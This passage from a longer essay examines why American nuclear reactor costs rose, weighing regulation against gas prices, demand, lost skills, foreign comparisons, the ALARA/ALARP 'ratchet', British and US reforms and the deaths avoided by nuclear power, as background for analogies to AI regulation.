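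### Gas, demand, skills and one-off designs

*Nuclear may have had bigger problems than over-regulation* (transhumanist_atom_understander, 2026) lists over-regulation, competition from natural gas and stagnant demand for electricity as rival explanations for why utilities stopped buying reactors. The pseudonymous essay was posted in November 2026 on LessWrong, an online forum where people often discuss AI risk. Its writer calls the explanations easy to list but hard to rank, and doesn't try to rank them, but complains that technology enthusiasts mostly hear about over-regulation.

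Gas plants are cheap to build, so nuclear power competes best when gas is expensive. The economist Davis points out that gas prices were at a record in real terms when American utilities returned to nuclear power in 2007. They applied to build 24 reactors in just over a year. Then fracking made gas cheap, and the financial crisis of 2008 ended growth in electricity demand. Utilities completed only two of the 14 reactors that received licences. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calculates that at recent Western construction costs, nuclear power would need a carbon tax of at least $265 a tonne to match a new gas plant.

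transhumanist_atom_understander suspects that the loss of demand did more damage than cheap gas. France is the clearest example. In 1988 its reactors ran at 61% of their full capacity on average, so it had little reason to build more. Because most of the cost of nuclear power is in construction, idle capacity is expensive. A reactor that runs at 61% of capacity has construction costs per unit of electricity almost 50% higher than one that runs at 90%.

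Cheap gas and flat demand, however, explain why utilities cancelled reactors much better than they explain why the cost per kilowatt quadrupled. They don't make concrete or welding more expensive, though they raised construction costs indirectly, because utilities slowed projects down and workers lost skills when orders dried up. Cancellations and rising costs need separate explanations, because people who cite nuclear power as a warning about AI regulation often treat the industry's decline as a measure of what regulation cost it.

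Interest is easier to connect to regulation, because new rules can delay construction and any delay adds interest. Lawsuits and late deliveries have the same effect. The Energy Information Administration found that the effect was modest for the reactors in its sample, partly because real interest rates were negative in five of the years between 1971 and 1981. Rates then rose sharply, which increased interest costs most for projects still unfinished in the 1980s.

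Lost skills seem to have mattered most at Vogtle. A Department of Energy report cited by Pielke attributes the project's problems to late deliveries, incomplete engineering at the start, a workforce without recent experience, and components that failed tests 40–80% of the time. *Insights into Construction Delays at the Vogtle Nuclear Plant* (2026), published on nuclear-news, a website critical of the industry, summarises testimony by the project's independent monitor, who listed the lack of a realistic schedule among the main causes of delay. Unit 4 cost less than Unit 3, which suggests the builders were learning.

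Komanoff blames Vogtle's lead owner, Georgia Power, which had also mismanaged two earlier reactors at the site. Heatmap News' *Nuclear Is Cheaper Than We Think It Is* (2026) reported on an analysis he published in September with James Boucher. They forecast that new American reactors will have an average overnight cost of $8,200 per kilowatt or less. Komanoff describes that as half of what Vogtle cost, but it is only about a quarter less than Pielke's overnight figure for Vogtle. If the forecast proves right while the NRC still regulates reactors, bad management will look like a larger part of Vogtle's problem.

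One-off designs are another common explanation. Four American manufacturers sold dozens of different designs, and each utility added its own preferences, so builders had few chances to apply what they had learned. *It's the Regulation, Stupid*, from the Breakthrough Institute, a pro-nuclear research organisation, rejects this as the main cause and argues that the focus on standard designs obscures the role of over-regulation.

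The evidence on whether standardising reactor designs lowers costs is mixed. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that costs rose within each of the four most widely built American designs, and that in three of the four, the first reactor was the cheapest. Repeating a design was therefore not enough to reduce costs. However, plants with the same reactor model differed in other ways, and new rules could force a builder to change a standard design during construction. The paper also cites earlier research that found savings from standardisation in France and the United States.

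Some of the expense comes from the technology itself. Vernon, who writes about energy, notes that a nuclear plant employs 20 times as many people as a gas plant of the same size, and says the NRC is only part of the reason. Operators have to manage a chain reaction, use materials that withstand radiation, and remove heat long after the reactor shuts down.

Coal plants also became more expensive to build. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) lists pollution controls, interest rates, falling productivity and longer construction among the reasons. Reactors would therefore have become somewhat more expensive even without the NRC. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) finds that environmentalist attitudes and policies are associated with higher construction costs for nuclear plants but not for coal plants, a difference that the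 trends affecting both don't explain. The author treats this as suggestive evidence that local opposition raised reactor costs. Such opposition is a separate cause from federal safety rules.

### Reactors in other countries

If the NRC made American reactors expensive, countries with other regulators should have built them more cheaply. Some did. The 2016 study by Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus covers 349 reactors in seven countries, or 58% of all those built worldwide. The Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* summarises it and calls the United States an outlier, with milder increases in many other countries and a steady decline in South Korea. Pielke combines its figures with newer data from China. His overnight costs, in 2010 dollars per kilowatt, include:

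| Country | Earlier reactors | Later reactors |
|---|---|---|
| United States | About 1,000 (1960s) | Up to nearly 11,000 (finished after Three Mile Island) |
| Japan | 1,300–2,400 (most of those begun by the late 1970s) | 2,200–5,700 (begun from the 1980s to 2004) |
| South Korea | About 3,500 (begun in 1972) | 1,762–2,061 (begun from 2008 to 2013) |
| China | About 5,180 (begun in 1987) | About 1,300 (most recent) |

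Koomey, Hultman and Grubler, in *A Reply to "Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors"*, objected that the 2016 study hid the cost of slow construction by leaving out interest. They also argued that little can be learned about later, large reactors from the small experimental ones of the 1950s and early 1960s, whose costs fell. In their reading, the data show costs rising from the 1970s onwards in every country except South Korea, whose national utility supplied the figures without an independent audit.

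The French figures also understate the cost, according to Koomey and colleagues. The official audit behind them left out €10 billion of engineering, labour and start-up costs. Adding these costs and the €23 billion of interest reported by the state utility raises the programme's cost from €73 billion to €106 billion.

France still did better than the United States. In a 2010 study of its 58 reactors, Komanoff found that real costs per kilowatt rose by 3–4% a year, which would roughly double them in 20 to 25 years. He also found that building many identical reactors at the same time substantially reduced costs. Costs rose only modestly within the first large series, and the big increases came when France moved to larger and more complex designs. Arnulf Grubler, who co-wrote the reply, takes a more pessimistic view of the French programme. He thinks it shows that reactors tend to become more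 complex and expensive as the technology develops, even under a government committed to building them.

China is the strongest evidence that costs need not rise. *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) found from public sources that Chinese construction costs had halved by the early 2000s and remained largely stable afterwards. Chinese reactors take five to six years to build, about half the time needed in France or the United States. The paper attributes China's record mainly to the replacement of imported parts with domestic ones, some of which cost half as much, but also to stable regulation, cheap state loans and standard designs.

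China added advanced safety features after the Fukushima accident in 2011, yet the costs reported by Liu and colleagues did not jump as American costs had after Three Mile Island. Stricter safety requirements can evidently be affordable when builders know them in advance and repeat the same design. But Eash-Gates and colleagues caution that independently verified figures are largely missing for China, Japan and South Korea. China also has state-owned builders and cheap financing, which American utilities lack, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of China's regulator.

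Reactor costs also rose where the NRC had no authority, which is the objection to blaming it for the increase. *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates* (Lang, 2017) found that costs in seven countries stopped falling and began to rise in the late 1960s and 1970s. The NRC took over from an earlier agency only in 1975. More recently, projects in Finland, France and Britain have run far over budget under their own national regulators.

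Defenders of the regulatory explanation can reply that American standards spread abroad. France, Japan and South Korea all began large programmes with American designs or reactors, and a country that buys a design also receives the changes made to satisfy the American regulator. An accident in one country can also lead regulators in others to tighten their rules. On this view, few countries were free of American influence, so rising costs elsewhere don't rule out the NRC as a cause.

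The timing Lang describes fits this reply, but it fits other explanations equally well, including the move to larger reactors. South Korea's record is harder to reconcile with the reply. The country began with a Westinghouse reactor, and its reported costs then fell for 25 years, including the period when American rules tightened fastest. If American standards were expensive in themselves, Korean reactors should have become more expensive too. But South Korea had a single utility that built one fixed design repeatedly, so it could adopt foreign standards without rebuilding half-finished plants. This again suggests that constant rule changes raised American costs more than the level of safety required.

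### The share due to regulation

Regulation plausibly caused between about a quarter and two-thirds of the rise in cost of American reactors begun between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s. The low end is close to the 22% that Forsyth and colleagues attribute to the regulator and the 30% that Eash-Gates and colleagues attribute to safety interference, both of which leave out some effects of regulation. The high end is the 64% implied by the Three Mile Island comparison, which also counts increases that regulation did not cause. The 1986 government study falls in between, since costs roughly doubled twice and the trend linked to start date accounts for one of the doublings, though regulation was not the only cause of that trend.

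A more exact figure would be misleading, partly because the causes multiply each other. Suppose a reactor would cost $100 under the old rules with good management, new rules double that cost, and bad management raises the doubled cost by 50%, to $300. Adding only the new rules to the original $100 reactor would raise its cost by $100, or 50% of the $200 increase. Removing only the new rules from the $300 reactor would save $150, or 75% of the increase. Both percentages are correct, and they would still differ with better data.

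The answer also depends on what counts as regulation. Vernon observes that operators often adopt stricter standards than the NRC requires because dealing with the agency is so expensive. An accountant might record that as a voluntary expense, though the operator would never have chosen it without a regulator. The costs of lawsuits, local opposition and the open-ended duty to reduce radiation doses are similarly hard to classify. At Vogtle, most of the documented causes of higher costs were failures of planning and manufacturing, so regulation's direct share was probably smaller. That share would be larger if earlier regulation also deserves blame for the thirty years without construction, when American builders lost their skills.

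## Whether a duty to keep reducing risk tightens without limit

The warning about AI could matter even if regulation caused only part of the rise in reactor costs. If that part came from a legal duty that can only grow stricter, any industry that took on the same duty could expect its costs to keep growing. Jack Devanney, an engineer and critic of American nuclear regulation, made the best-known argument that it contains such a duty. Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, brought the argument to a wider audience.

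### Devanney's argument

Devanney's *ALARA* begins in 1971, when the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, proposed that reactors keep radiation exposures "as low as practicable". After much debate, the government adopted the policy in 1975 and changed "practicable" to "reasonably achievable". Devanney thinks the new rule made regulators ask whether the plant could afford a further reduction, rather than whether the reduction was worth its cost, as they normally would.

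A regulator has to decide what "reasonably achievable" means. If a plant can pay for a new safety measure and still sell its electricity, the measure was evidently achievable, so the regulator can reasonably demand anything that leaves nuclear power competitive with coal or gas. When engineers make reactors cheaper, the regulator can demand another measure that uses up the saving. Nuclear power can therefore match its rivals' prices but never undercut them. Because regulators seldom withdraw a demand, nuclear power stays expensive when its rivals become cheaper.

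The following sequence uses invented figures, in cents per kilowatt-hour:

| What happens | Price of coal power | Cost of nuclear power before new rules | Cost of the new rules | Cost of nuclear power afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 6 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| A better design saves 1 cent | 6 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Coal becomes more expensive | 8 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Coal becomes cheaper | 5 | 8 | 0 | 8 |

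By the last row, nuclear power costs 3 cents more than coal power, and utilities stop ordering reactors. Without the added rules it would have cost 3 cents in total. The company that paid for the better design gained nothing from it, so Devanney expects investors to stop funding improvements. He thinks established suppliers come to like the system because it protects them from cheaper competitors.

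In his account, this is roughly what happened in the United States. Fossil fuel prices soared in the 1970s, and the cost of nuclear power rose with them. Coal became cheaper after 1980, and construction of new nuclear plants stopped. He argues that regulators then drove up the cost of running the existing plants, mainly with paperwork that required more staff. As evidence, he cites three Spanish reactors that normally employ 850 people but ran with only 120 while the rest stayed home during the COVID-19 pandemic. But a plant can postpone repairs, training and refuelling for a while, so the number of unnecessary staff is probably smaller than this suggests.

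### What the law requires

The legal wording gives Devanney little support. The NRC's regulations define ALARA partly by the economics of improvements "in relation to benefits to the public health and safety", and the definition doesn't mention the price of other energy. In 1975 the NRC set a dollar threshold for this comparison. Once a reactor's emissions met certain design guides, the utility had to add more equipment only if it cost less than $1,000 for each person-rem (a unit of radiation dose summed over a population) avoided.

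British law fits his description even less, since ALARP disregards the duty holder's ability to pay. If a new design halves the cost of a reactor, a filter that was too expensive for the risk it removed is still too expensive, because neither the price of the filter nor the risk has changed.

The British duty also has an upper limit on required spending. If removing a risk completely would be worth £0.8 million, as in the earlier example of a reactor safety system, and the disproportion factor is 10, the duty holder must spend up to £7.2 million on a measure that removes 90% of the risk. The limit falls to £0.72 million for a second measure that removes 90% of what remains, and to £0.072 million for a third. However many measures engineers invent, the total can never exceed £8 million, ten times the value of removing the original risk.

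That limit can rise over time. HSE increases the value of a prevented death as incomes grow, and new research may show that a hazard is worse than people thought. Cheaper equipment also brings more measures within the limit, although the duty holder then pays less for each. ALARP can therefore become stricter for decades even when everyone applies it correctly, but the price of coal or gas does not affect how strict it is.

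Devanney's argument is better understood as a claim about how regulators behave in practice, and the evidence for that claim is mixed. Costs in South Korea fell for 25 years, so the regulator's requirements there didn't use up every saving. The best-run American projects of 1987 cost about 40% less than the median plant under the same regulator, which counts against the idea that a company gains nothing by building more cheaply. But the regulator could still have kept raising costs across the whole industry.

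A weaker version of the argument is more plausible. When nuclear power is much cheaper than its rivals, companies can absorb the cost of new requirements and have less reason to fight them. High fossil fuel prices in the 1970s could have let rules accumulate this way even if no regulator was aiming at a particular price.

### Regulators who get the blame

One of Devanney's own examples points to a different cause. At a government laboratory in Idaho, a forklift dribbled slightly radioactive water along a road because workers had not fully drained a container for used fuel. The laboratory dug a half-mile trench along the forklift's path and then had the whole road repaved. The new surface contained local industrial slag with so much natural thorium that it was more radioactive than the material removed.

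The laboratory wasn't selling electricity, so the price of coal can't have determined how much it spent. Devanney explains that the officials were spending other people's money, and that the work corrected the mistake at no cost to them.

Regulators have a similar incentive. The public can blame an inspector who approves a reactor that later has an accident. But when an inspector's demands make a reactor too expensive to build, nobody can identify the people who later fall ill from a coal plant's smoke. Inspectors therefore risk little personally by demanding too much, even if the law requires only reasonable precautions.

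The fullest official account of this problem is the final report of Britain's Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, published in November 2025 with 47 recommendations. The taskforce's chair was John Fingleton, an economist who once ran the Office of Fair Trading, a consumer and competition regulator. In *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, Fingleton (2025) tells the prime minister that the system "punishes failure but cannot reward success". He calculates that one of the two reactors under construction at Hinkley Point C could prevent 4.8 million tonnes of carbon emissions a year by replacing gas, but regulators can't take that benefit into account in individual decisions.

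Fingleton writes that ALARP "sometimes functions as a ratchet", and his best evidence concerns radiation doses. British inspectors normally stop asking for improvements once doses are below certain levels. In 2006 the regulator lowered several of these levels because average doses in the industry had fallen, although it wrote in its own guidance that estimates of the risk from radiation had not changed significantly.

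For a member of the public living near a nuclear site, the level was 0.02 millisieverts (a unit of radiation dose) a year. The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year, almost all of it from natural sources and medical procedures, and a transatlantic flight adds about 0.08. Fingleton found that inspectors and duty holders treated the level as a target, although officially it was only a guide to when inspectors could stop.

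Standards of good practice can rise in the same way. If a company builds a reactor with an extra safety feature and inspectors come to regard the feature as good practice, the next company has to include it or explain why not. When Hitachi-GE submitted its Advanced Boiling Water Reactor for assessment in Britain, some inspectors objected to the position of the pool for used fuel, citing a 30-centimetre lifting limit from Sizewell B, a reactor of a fundamentally different design. One alternative discussed was a ramp that needed a structure 230 metres long. ONR eventually accepted the original layout, so the standard didn't rise, but the company spent a lot of time and money on the argument.

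### Operators who don't object

Hitachi-GE was unusual in arguing its case. According to Fingleton, duty holders rarely challenge regulators because they fear delay or damage to their reputation. One company told the taskforce that it had rejected modular manufacturing, which could have saved substantial time and money. It said this was partly because it thought the regulator wouldn't like the idea, but the regulator told the taskforce that nobody had asked.

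Practitioners describe the same habit. In *Nuclear regulations in transition*, Bishop (2025) reports never having seen a duty holder push back in more than 30 years of work on safety-related control systems. Hazards Forum's *Risk regulation and innovation what needs to change* describes a discussion in which safety specialists complain that people increasingly understand ALARP to mean as low as the regulator will permit. They add that over-compliance "may be the rational response".

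Suppose an inspector asks about a filter that would cost £3 million. The company is sure that the law doesn't require it, but proving this would take four months, and each month of delay costs £2 million. Winning the argument would cost £8 million, so the company buys the filter. If inspectors then treat the filter as good practice, the next company faces a stricter standard that no regulator had to justify.

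Something like this seems to have happened during the assessment of the Hitachi-GE reactor. The company added high-efficiency air filters to two ventilation systems, an expensive change that reduced exposure by about one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. The limit for the public is 1 millisievert a year, and under the standard model of radiation risk each millisievert adds about 0.005% to a person's lifetime chance of a fatal cancer. The filters would therefore reduce each person's chance by

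0.0001 × 0.00005 = 0.000000005,

or 1 in 200 million for each year of operation. At £2 million for a prevented death, that is worth one penny per person per year. Even if 10,000 people each received the full benefit for 60 years, the total would be £6,000, and a disproportion factor of 10 would raise the most the company had to spend to £60,000. A correct application of ALARP would almost certainly have ruled the filters out.

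Companies that do object to safety requirements can save a lot of money. The Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads, argued for less demanding earthquake protection at a new facility and saved about £94 million and nine months. But much of the British nuclear industry consists of near-monopolies with weak financial reasons to cut costs. Competing companies that spend their own money would have stronger reasons to object, so requirements might tighten more slowly in another industry under the same legal duty.

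### How strong the British evidence is

Fingleton's examples show that a ratchet exists, but not how often it operates or how much of a British reactor's cost it explains. They are also hard to check, because the taskforce promised confidentiality so that people would speak openly, and it doesn't cite the evidence behind its case studies. Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex criticise this in Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026). They also object that the taskforce took the government's commitment to nuclear power as given and never compared nuclear power with other energy sources.

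In ONR's own 2024 survey, however, 72% of the 150 stakeholders who responded agreed that the regulator acts proportionately. That doesn't refute Fingleton, since people used to excessive caution may regard it as proportionate. But it suggests that most people who deal with ONR don't routinely see grossly excessive demands.

Overlapping regulators, rather than ALARP, also caused some of the waste that Fingleton found. At Winfrith, a former research site in Dorset, workers had spent four years removing asbestos from an old reactor when responsibility passed to a different regulator. The new regulator withdrew the approved plan and demanded an extra licence, though the contractor already had one. This delayed the same work by a year and cost about £8.5 million. Any industry with overlapping regulators could have this problem, even if every rule had a fixed stopping point.

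### The proposed cure

Recommendation 8 of the review would replace gross disproportion with a test of proportionality. Fingleton wants regulations to list what a duty holder should weigh:

- the nature of the hazard
- how likely it is to occur
- how much harm it could do, and to how many people
- the cost, time and difficulty of the safety measure
- any relevant official guidance
- whether the measure might prevent "a desirable activity from taking place"

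The last item is the biggest change. It would let a company argue that a measure was disproportionate because it would stop the reactor from being built. The test would then count the benefits of unbuilt plants, which it has largely left out. But any company could make this argument about any expensive measure, so the item might also protect badly designed projects. Nail points out that the effect would reach well beyond nuclear power.

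Removing "grossly" might do less about trivial risks than the review implies. Fingleton reports that in practice the disproportion factor is 10 where a risk is close to unacceptable and falls to 1 where it is broadly acceptable, so the test for the smallest risks is already an ordinary comparison of cost and benefit. The change would mostly relax demands about larger risks, but the review's most striking examples of waste concern tiny ones. A more lenient test also wouldn't much help a company that buys an unnecessary filter to avoid an argument, because the company never applies the test.

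Two other recommendations address that problem more directly. Under Recommendation 6, the government would define tolerable risk and direct regulators to treat any risk at or below the broadly acceptable level as ALARP, unless there are strong reasons not to. Under Recommendation 7, regulators would revise their numerical targets to match. With both in place, inspectors and companies would know when a risk had been reduced enough. Fingleton also wants companies to use cost-benefit analysis more often, since most of their ALARP assessments rest on qualitative arguments, and he wants ONR to appoint internal challengers to question overcautious decisions.

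### What Britain has changed so far

The UK government accepted all 47 recommendations in March 2026, according to Innovation News Network's *Reforming nuclear regulation* (2026), but it chose to define gross disproportion instead of adopting Recommendation 8 as written. It also plans to let ONR consider climate change, economic growth and national security, which would address the incentive to ignore the benefits of a reactor. It asked an expert panel to define tolerable risk for the nuclear sector by June 2026 and ruled out changes to the legal dose limits.

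In July, ONR (2026) proposed new Safety Assessment Principles that would reverse part of the earlier tightening. The dose level for people living near a site would rise from 0.02 to 0.1 millisieverts a year, and the level for site staff who don't work with radiation would rise from 0.1 to 0.5. ONR would rename these levels "Regulatory Focus Levels" and tell inspectors not to seek further improvements once a site meets them. ONR also says the levels are not targets for duty holders. It published the proposal before receiving the panel's findings and planned to issue the final version by the end of 2026.

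The fivefold increase shows that a regulator can loosen a standard as well as tighten it. But the loosening took 20 years and a review commissioned by the prime minister, while the original tightening took only a routine update.

Other changes have been easier because they need no legislation. The UK government's *Ways of working principles to guide the application of ALARP and BAT* calls for companies to be able to get a second opinion. ONR's *Positive progress made on nuclear Taskforce recommendations to reduce regulatory complexity* (2026) says ONR now takes the lead on major projects that involve several regulators. World Nuclear News reports that ONR has also set up a forum where chief executives and officials discuss behaviour that causes unnecessary delay.

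The harder reforms are late. *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reports that the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, found significant progress on only 10 of the 47 recommendations by the end of September, and found that some of the promised clarifications about risk were more than 90 days overdue. In the same week, ONR published a policy reminding inspectors that good practice is a regulatory concept, not one prescribed by law. In November, *UK Races to Rewrite Nuclear Rules by 2027* (Bradstock, 2026) noted that the government still aimed to finish the whole programme by the end of 2027.

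### The American reforms

The United States has gone further in questioning the science behind the rules. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider both ALARA and the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that any dose of radiation carries a risk proportional to its size. The order also set an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors. It gave the NRC until February 2026 to propose new rules on radiation and licensing, and until November 2026 to complete them.

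Devanney objects that ALARA never treats a dose as low enough to leave alone. The linear model contributes to this by giving some value to every reduction. But that value shrinks with the dose, as the air filter example shows, so a regulator can accept the model and still refuse to spend money on tiny doses. Britain has chosen that approach. Fingleton notes that some critics believe in a safe threshold, and that even the international commission that recommends the linear model acknowledges uncertainty about low doses. Abandoning the model would be more accurate and cheaper if a safe threshold exists, but even if none does, regulators could achieve most of the saving by comparing costs with benefits properly.

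### The case for keeping the duty

In *Fission for Algorithms*, Guerra and Khlaaf defend ALARA and the linear model against the American order. They argue that nobody has produced a well-researched and tested alternative to either, and they warn that the order also makes the NRC less independent. A government in a hurry to power data centres could then skew the cost-benefit analysis to justify exposing the public to more radiation.

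Guerra and Khlaaf object partly because of who benefits. The usual case for tolerating some risk from a reactor is that the people nearby, or at least the country, get electricity in return. If a reactor supplies only a company's data centres, the neighbours bear the same risk for a less certain benefit. Some AI companies also invest in the nuclear firms that would supply them, so they have a stake in how quickly regulators approve a design. Guerra and Khlaaf add that an accident caused by haste could destroy public trust in nuclear power and slow the move away from fossil fuels.

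These are good reasons for a government to be careful about how it fixes the ratchet, but they don't show that regulators apply the duty well now. A regulator can stop asking for filters that save a penny a year without giving up ALARA, the linear model or its independence. The argument about independence is harder to answer. Fingleton wants the government to set the level of tolerable risk because it is a judgement about what society values, but a government with that power can also raise the level to please an industry.

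Challenges from regulators also make some designs safer. Bishop, who agrees that the British system is too averse to risk, recalls a case in which the regulator rejected a design because it let a less critical system change the behaviour of a more critical one. In a reactor, such a design could let a fault in the everyday operating equipment disable the emergency shutdown equipment. Correcting such a flaw takes time and money, and in a project's accounts the cost would look much like the cost of the argument over Hitachi-GE's fuel pool.

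## What the unbuilt reactors cost and what the safety rules bought

Higher reactor costs would count against regulation only if the extra safety wasn't worth the money. The warning's second premise is that it wasn't, because countries that built fewer reactors burned more fossil fuel, which kills more people than nuclear power does.

### Deaths per unit of electricity

Researchers usually compare energy sources by deaths per terawatt-hour, which is about as much electricity as 150,000 people in the European Union use in a year. Our World in Data's *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?* gives these rates, which cover accidents and air pollution but leave out climate change:

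| Source | Deaths per terawatt-hour |
|---|---|
| Coal | 25 |
| Oil | 18 |
| Gas | 3 |
| Hydropower | 1.3 |
| Wind | 0.04 |
| Nuclear | 0.03 |
| Solar | 0.02 |

The nuclear rate assumes 433 deaths from the 1986 accident at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, and 2,314 from the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan. Dividing these by the world's nuclear output from 1965 to 2021 gives

(433 + 2,314) / 96,876 ≈ 0.03.

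Almost all the Fukushima deaths came from the evacuation rather than radiation. The Chernobyl death toll is more disputed. Our World in Data's *Nuclear Energy* (2020) mentions older estimates of 16,000 to 60,000 deaths, which rely on the linear no-threshold model. At 60,000 deaths, the nuclear rate would be about 0.64 deaths per terawatt-hour, still less than a quarter of the rate for gas.

The fossil fuel rates are probably too low. They come from a 2007 study of European power stations, which have stricter pollution controls than most. Newer research on air pollution suggests the worldwide rates could be four to nine times higher.

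### What would have replaced the reactors

To calculate from these rates how many deaths a reactor prevents, we need to know what would otherwise have produced its electricity. In *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power* (2013), the climate scientists Kharecha and Hansen assumed that coal would have replaced each reactor that ran at more than 65% of its capacity and gas the rest, so coal would have supplied about 95% of the electricity. They then applied death rates similar to those in the table, with a higher rate for coal in China, and subtracted about 4,900 deaths caused by nuclear power.

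Kharecha and Hansen concluded that nuclear power prevented 1.84 million deaths between 1971 and 2009. The death rates they used could be wrong by a factor of four in either direction, and so could the total. The total depends even more on which fuel would have replaced nuclear power. If gas had replaced every reactor, the same method would give only about 180,000 prevented deaths. They argue that coal was the likelier substitute because utilities built most reactors before 1990, when efficient gas plants suited to running continuously were not yet available. That argument doesn't apply to reactors that American utilities cancelled after fracking made gas cheap.

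Benjamin Sovacool and colleagues criticised Kharecha and Hansen's paper. In their *Response to comment*, Kharecha and Hansen (2013) denied that they had assumed nuclear power was the only major alternative to fossil fuels or picked the worst estimates for coal. But their total covers reactors that utilities built, so it doesn't show how many more utilities would have built under looser rules.

Germany provides a more direct test, because it closed working reactors after Fukushima. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, studied the ten reactors that closed between 2011 and 2017. They trained a machine-learning model on hourly data to predict each power station's output from demand, fuel prices and the weather. Then they ran it with and without the closures, assuming the same growth in wind and solar power both times.

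The closures removed about 53 terawatt-hours of nuclear electricity a year. Hard coal replaced more than half of it, and imports and gas replaced most of the rest. The extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year, or 21 for each terawatt-hour lost, close to the rate for coal. Jarvis and colleagues put the total cost at $12.2 billion a year, of which $8.7 billion was the value of those lives at $7.9 million each. The $12.2 billion total falls to $6.4 billion if each life is valued at $3 million, or to $10.4 billion if the closures encouraged Germany to build more renewables.

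The final version, published under the same title (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022), gives a lower range of €3–8 billion a year. Deschenes (2022) explains in *Out of phase* that this version uses data up to 2019.

Germany's new wind and solar power would have displaced coal if the country had not closed reactors. Coal output instead stayed roughly constant from 2010 to 2017 while renewables grew quickly, which can make it look as if wind and solar replaced the reactors. An article in State of the Planet, Columbia University's climate news site, describes a study that uses similar reasoning to examine what would have happened if Germany and Japan had cut coal and gas instead of nuclear power.

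All of Japan's reactors stopped within 14 months of the Fukushima accident, and imported fossil fuel raised electricity prices by up to 38% in some regions. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2020) compared regions where prices rose by different amounts. They found that people used less electricity where prices rose more, especially in winter, and that more people died in very cold weather. They estimate that if electricity had stayed cheaper, at least 1,280 fewer people would have died between 2011 and 2014 in the cities they studied, which hold 28% of Japan's population.

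If the rest of the country was similar, the total would be about 4,600 deaths. Neidell and colleagues compare their result with 1,232 deaths from the evacuation and a projected 130 from radiation. Their estimate doesn't include deaths from the smoke produced by burning extra fossil fuel. But using less electricity doesn't always increase deaths. In *Heat-Related Mortality in Japan after the 2011 Fukushima Disaster*, Kim, Gasparrini and colleagues (2017) expected more deaths from summer heat where people had cut their electricity use most, but found 5–9% fewer.

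### How much safety looser rules could give up

Closing a working reactor is more wasteful than never building one, because the owner has already paid for construction. The German and Japanese studies therefore don't settle whether stricter rules for new reactors were worth their cost.

Suppose looser rules had let American utilities build 50 more one-gigawatt reactors, and these had run at 90% of capacity for 40 years. They would have produced about 15,800 terawatt-hours of electricity. The table below values the result using the death rates given earlier, Kharecha and Hansen's emission rates, and Jarvis and colleagues' figures of $7.9 million for a life and $50 for a tonne of carbon dioxide. Jarvis and colleagues also cite estimates that the Fukushima accident will cost $330–750 billion.

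| What the reactors would have replaced | Deaths avoided | Value of health and climate benefits | Fukushima-sized accidents that would cancel the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 394,000 | $3.9 trillion | 5 to 12 |
| Gas | 47,000 | $0.8 trillion | 1 or 2 |
| Wind or solar power | Almost none | Almost none | Less than 1 |

Counting only deaths understates the harm from nuclear accidents. It would take about 20 accidents with Fukushima's death toll to offset the lives saved by replacing gas, but only one or two to offset the benefit if economic damage is included. The table leaves out any difference in the price of electricity.

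Looser rules would also have applied to the roughly 100 reactors the United States built, so 150 reactors in total would have carried the extra risk. Jarvis and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's reactors have a 50% chance of an accident as bad as Fukushima every 60 to 150 years. At that rate, 150 reactors would average 0.06 to 0.16 such accidents over 40 years. To cause one more such accident in that time, looser rules would have to make accidents roughly 7 to 17 times as likely.

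Dropping the requirement for a filter that saves a penny a year wouldn't do that, but dropping the containment building or the emergency cooling system might. The second premise is therefore plausible for the least useful rules, provided that fossil fuels supplied the power the unbuilt reactors would have, but these figures can't justify removing the rules as a whole.

The low death rate of nuclear power doesn't justify that either, because reactors achieved it with the rules in force. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 destroyed much of a reactor core, yet Kharecha and Hansen report that no one has conclusively attributed a death to its radiation. The plant had a strong containment building. Chernobyl's reactor had no comparable structure, and its explosion spread fallout across Europe.

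Weak oversight also contributed to Fukushima. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) cites research that found Japan's system had encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge about risks, even as operators followed formal procedures. Similarly, the number of American design guides had grown almost sevenfold in the years before Three Mile Island, but the presidential commission that investigated the accident blamed poor training and confusing control rooms more than faulty equipment. The number of rules is therefore a poor measure of how much safety they provide.

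### Accidents and public consent

Orders for new U.S. reactors collapsed in 1975, as growth in electricity demand slowed and construction costs rose. That was four years before the accident at Three Mile Island. Utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973, fewer than 30 in 1974 and no more than four in any year from 1975 to 1978, then none for about three decades. These dates don't fit well with another argument made by defenders of strict rules, that accidents damaged the industry more than regulation did because they turned the public against it.

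The accident made matters worse, but the 72% decline in worldwide construction that some writers associate with it probably also reflects the earlier collapse in orders. A reactor ordered in 1975 would not have started construction until a few years later.

Just Security (2025), an online journal of law and security policy, reports that countries were more than 90% less likely to build nuclear plants after Chernobyl than before. The accident may not explain all of that drop, because oil prices also fell sharply in 1986 and France already had more reactors than it could fully use.

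The political effects are easier to see in particular countries. Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, and Italy had shut its last reactors by 1990. In Germany, where protests had begun in the 1970s, Chernobyl's fallout made nuclear power a central political issue, but the country decided to abandon it only after the Greens entered government in 1998. That government banned new reactors and negotiated the closure of existing ones by about 2022. Angela Merkel's government later extended the life of the newest reactors into the 2030s.

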